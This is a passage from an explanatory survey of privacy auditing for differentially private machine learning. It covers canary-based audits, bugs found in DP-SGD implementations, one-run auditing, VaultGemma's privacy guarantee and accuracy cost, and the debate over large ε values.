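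The number of runs also limits the lower bound on ε that an audit can establish. With 1,000 runs of each kind, even an attack that makes no errors gives a lower bound of only 5.6. To contradict a claim of ε = 8 by this method, the tester would need about 11,000 runs of each kind with no errors.

### Bugs in private training code

In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) audited a published variant of DP-SGD called backpropagation clipping. Its designers reported 98.9% accuracy on MNIST with an ε of 0.21, about 30 times better than the state of the art. The auditors made a canary by giving a digit from the test set a wrong label and adding a checkerboard pattern in one corner. They trained 100,000 models with the canary and 100,000 without it, and guessed "member" when a model's loss on the canary was below 2.64.

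The attack was right for 4,922 of the models trained with the canary and wrong for 174 of the others. This gave a lower bound on ε of 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value, with a chance of error below one in ten billion. Tramèr and colleagues used separate models to choose the canary and the threshold, so these choices could not inflate the result. They estimate that 1,000 models, or about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence.

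The cause was a mistake about averaging. The code averaged the loss over a batch of 4,096 records, which divided each record's gradient by 4,096 before clipping. It also divided the clipping limit by 4,096 when it calculated the noise, so the noise was 4,096 times too small. The designers accepted the finding and began correcting the code. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two similar mistakes in other private training software.

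An audit of the finished model can show that something is wrong but not where, so a tester who has the code can check the program's internal steps as well. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) ran programs on two datasets that differed in one record, keeping the random noise the same. At each step that adds noise, they checked whether the input differed between the two runs by more than the maximum the programmer had declared. If the declared maximum is 1 and the inputs differ by 4, the program adds only a quarter of the noise it should. With this and related checks, they found 13 privacy violations across 12 open-source libraries, including Opacus, which many developers use for DP-SGD.

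### How close an audit can get

An audit can also test whether the theoretical limit is higher than it needs to be. If the best attacks always stayed far below it, developers could perhaps add less noise. In 2021 Milad Nasr, Papernot and others nearly reached the limit, but only by training thousands of models on a dataset containing only the canary.

*Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) measured a privacy loss close to the proven limit on ordinary datasets, using only two training runs. The auditor sees every weight update and inserts a canary gradient, which is zero except for one entry of size *C*. After rescaling, that entry in the noisy update averages 1 if the canary is present and 0 if it is not. Each training step therefore provides a new trial.

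They also used the fact that the noise is Gaussian. For such noise, a single number μ describes every possible combination of TPR and FPR:

$$\mu=\Phi^{-1}(1-\text{FPR})-\Phi^{-1}(1-\text{TPR})$$

Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into standard deviations on the normal curve. In the example with 300 hits and 10 false alarms, the cautious rates of 27.2% and 1.83% give a μ of 1.48. At a δ of 10⁻⁵, that corresponds to an ε of about 7, compared with 2.7 from the general formula. The higher ε depends on the noise having the assumed shape.

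With a claimed ε of 8 on CIFAR-10, the audit found a lower bound of 7.1. The proof is therefore nearly exact for an attacker who sees all the updates, as a participant in federated learning might. When the auditor could only insert an image and look at the finished model, the lower bound was about 1.6, and on a dataset of random pixels and labels it was close to zero. These lower results may mean that hiding the intermediate updates protects the data, or that better black-box attacks exist but have not been found.

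Nasr and colleagues tested which mistakes their method could detect by planting three bugs in code with a claimed ε of 1.27. One bug made the noise slightly too small. Their method detected it when the true ε had risen to 1.57, while the older methods still missed it at 2.17. But because Nasr and colleagues audited single steps, they would probably miss a mistake in how the program picks its random groups.

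They also tested clipping without noise, which some researchers had thought might protect privacy by itself. Across 2,000 models, the lower bound on ε was between 23 and 41, depending on the clipping limit. The highest bound obtainable from that many models was 44, so clipping alone protected the canary very little.

### Auditing from one training run

Even two runs are too many for a model that costs millions to train. A single run could include all 2,000 canaries from the earlier example, with about half of them inserted. But because the canaries would share a model, their results would not be independent, and the confidence intervals for TPR and FPR would no longer be valid.

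Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, found a test that is valid in this case. The auditor flips a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, trains once, and scores all the canaries. They guess "included" for the highest scores and "excluded" for the lowest, and make no guess about the rest. If δ is negligible, differential privacy limits the chance that any guess is right to

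$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$$

If each example is included in training with probability 1/2 and the training algorithm is differentially private with ε = 4, a guess about whether an example was included is right with probability at most 98.2%. Steinke and colleagues proved that the number of right guesses is no more likely to reach any given total than if each guess were independently right with that probability, so the auditor can use a binomial test. If 300 of 310 guesses are right, the lower bound on ε at 95% confidence is about 2.9.

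The audits in the table all test the same kind of network on CIFAR-10, using canary gradients and access to every update. For the two-run audits, Nasr and colleagues calculated ordinary confidence intervals and Bayesian intervals, which rest on different assumptions.

| Claimed ε | Two runs, confidence interval | Two runs, Bayesian interval | One run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 3.40 | 3.73 | 1.8 |
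| 8 | 5.80 | 7.09 | 3.5 |

The one-run audit used 5,000 canaries and lowered the model's accuracy from 78% to 76%. Its bounds are lower partly because the test makes no assumption about the algorithm. Steinke and colleagues calculated that for simple Gaussian noise with a true ε of 4.38, their test would give a bound of only 2.675, even with 100,000 records. Both teams also tried several settings on the same results and reported the highest bound, so the true confidence is somewhat below the stated 95%.

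Later work has improved both the statistics and the canaries. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes a 2024 variant by Mahloujifar and colleagues in which the auditor arranges the canaries in sets, trains on one from each set and then tries to guess which ones were used. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports that this variant gives consistently higher bounds. Using optimised images as canaries gave bounds several times higher than using random or mislabelled ones. The gains were less reliable at ε = 1, where the noise hides most of what the model memorises.

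Canaries in the same training run can also make one another harder to detect. *Detectability without Interference* (Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues, 2026) presents IBIS, a method for designing canaries that are easy to detect but have little effect on one another's scores. It does this partly by pushing the canaries' internal representations in the model towards right angles to each other.

### Language models with a guarantee

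Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025 with one billion parameters, was then the largest open-weight language model trained from the start with differential privacy. Many developers apply DP-SGD only when fine-tuning. *VaultGemma* (2025) points out that the guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data, and that the model may already have memorised private text from its original training.

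VaultGemma's guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. At an FPR of 0.1%, this limits an attack's TPR to 0.74%. To meet this guarantee, Google used about 518,000 text sequences in each of 100,000 training steps, so that the noise was small relative to the sum of the gradients.

The guarantee protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person or a document. A sequence may hold several short documents or part of a long one. Some documents appear in the training data up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. For seven identical sequences, the standard argument multiplies ε by seven, giving 14, which is too large to usefully limit an attack. The guarantee weakens in the same way for a fact about someone that appears on many web pages.

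Privacy also cost a good deal of accuracy. The table gives scores on four standard tests of knowledge and common sense.

| Model | ARC-E | HellaSwag | SIQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 51.8 | 39.1 | 46.2 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B, without privacy | 71.3 | 61.0 | 49.3 | 39.8 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 51.1 | 47.9 | – | 6.0 |

The loss is largest on TriviaQA, which asks for specific facts. Private training limits how much the model can depend on any single sequence, which makes rare facts hard to learn. Privacy doesn't account for the whole gap, because Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training recipe. Google says VaultGemma performs about as well as non-private models from about five years earlier. That is a little generous on HellaSwag, where GPT-2 did clearly better.

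Google also gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50, allowing for small differences. The model reproduced none of the passages, while every earlier Gemma model had memorised some. This is encouraging, but a test for copied text is much less sensitive than a membership audit with canaries.

*Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) shows how little such a test can reveal about ε. It audits two open models, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, after fine-tuning with DP-SGD. In the simplest case, its theoretical limit on extraction is tanh(ε/2), which is 0.46 at ε = 1 and above 0.96 for any ε over 4. Finding no extraction at those values is therefore no evidence that the code is correct. Only eight settings had a limit low enough to test, all with much smaller values of ε, and extraction stayed within the limit in all eight.

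*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) calls the construction of the canaries a central design choice in a membership audit. One proposal from 2025 builds them from the least common pairs of neighbouring words, so that they look unlike the rest of the data. Another, for auditing synthetic text from a fine-tuned model, joins openings sampled from the private data to generated endings.

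### Whether a large ε protects anyone

Many developers accept an ε of 8 or more to keep their models accurate, and Aerni and colleagues mention deployments with values around 50. Part of the case for doing so is that Gaussian noise protects better than its ε implies, because ε and δ describe only one point on the curve of possible attacks. The table gives the highest possible TPR at an FPR of 0.1%, with δ at 10⁻⁵.

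| ε | Limit from ε and δ alone | Limit for Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.24% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 0.48% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 7.7% |
| 50 | 100% | 99.98% |

The Gaussian limit is still useful at ε = 8, but by ε = 50 neither limit is. DP-SGD's random sampling changes the curve somewhat, so the last column is only a guide to the protection DP-SGD gives, and developers would do better to publish the whole curve.

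In the tests described earlier, DP-SGD with an ε above 100 million leaked less information than five defences of similar accuracy that had no guarantee. In the blog post *Paper highlight*, the privacy consultant Ted concludes from this that very large values of ε still seem much better than no limit. A little noise may be enough to stop known attacks.

The objection is that those attacks may improve. Ted notes that stronger tests by Aerni and colleagues found much more leakage from the other defences, and he warns against relying on measured risk alone when real people's data are at stake. With an ε of 100 million, no proof rules out a similar increase for DP-SGD. The attacker's access matters too. The audits at ε = 8 found a bound of 1.6 when the attacker saw the finished model, but 7.1 when the attacker saw the updates.

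Both sides can accept DP-SGD with a very large ε as a good empirical defence. A developer who uses it that way should report canary tests that use the strongest available attacks, as for any other defence without a proof, and should not present ε as a guarantee.
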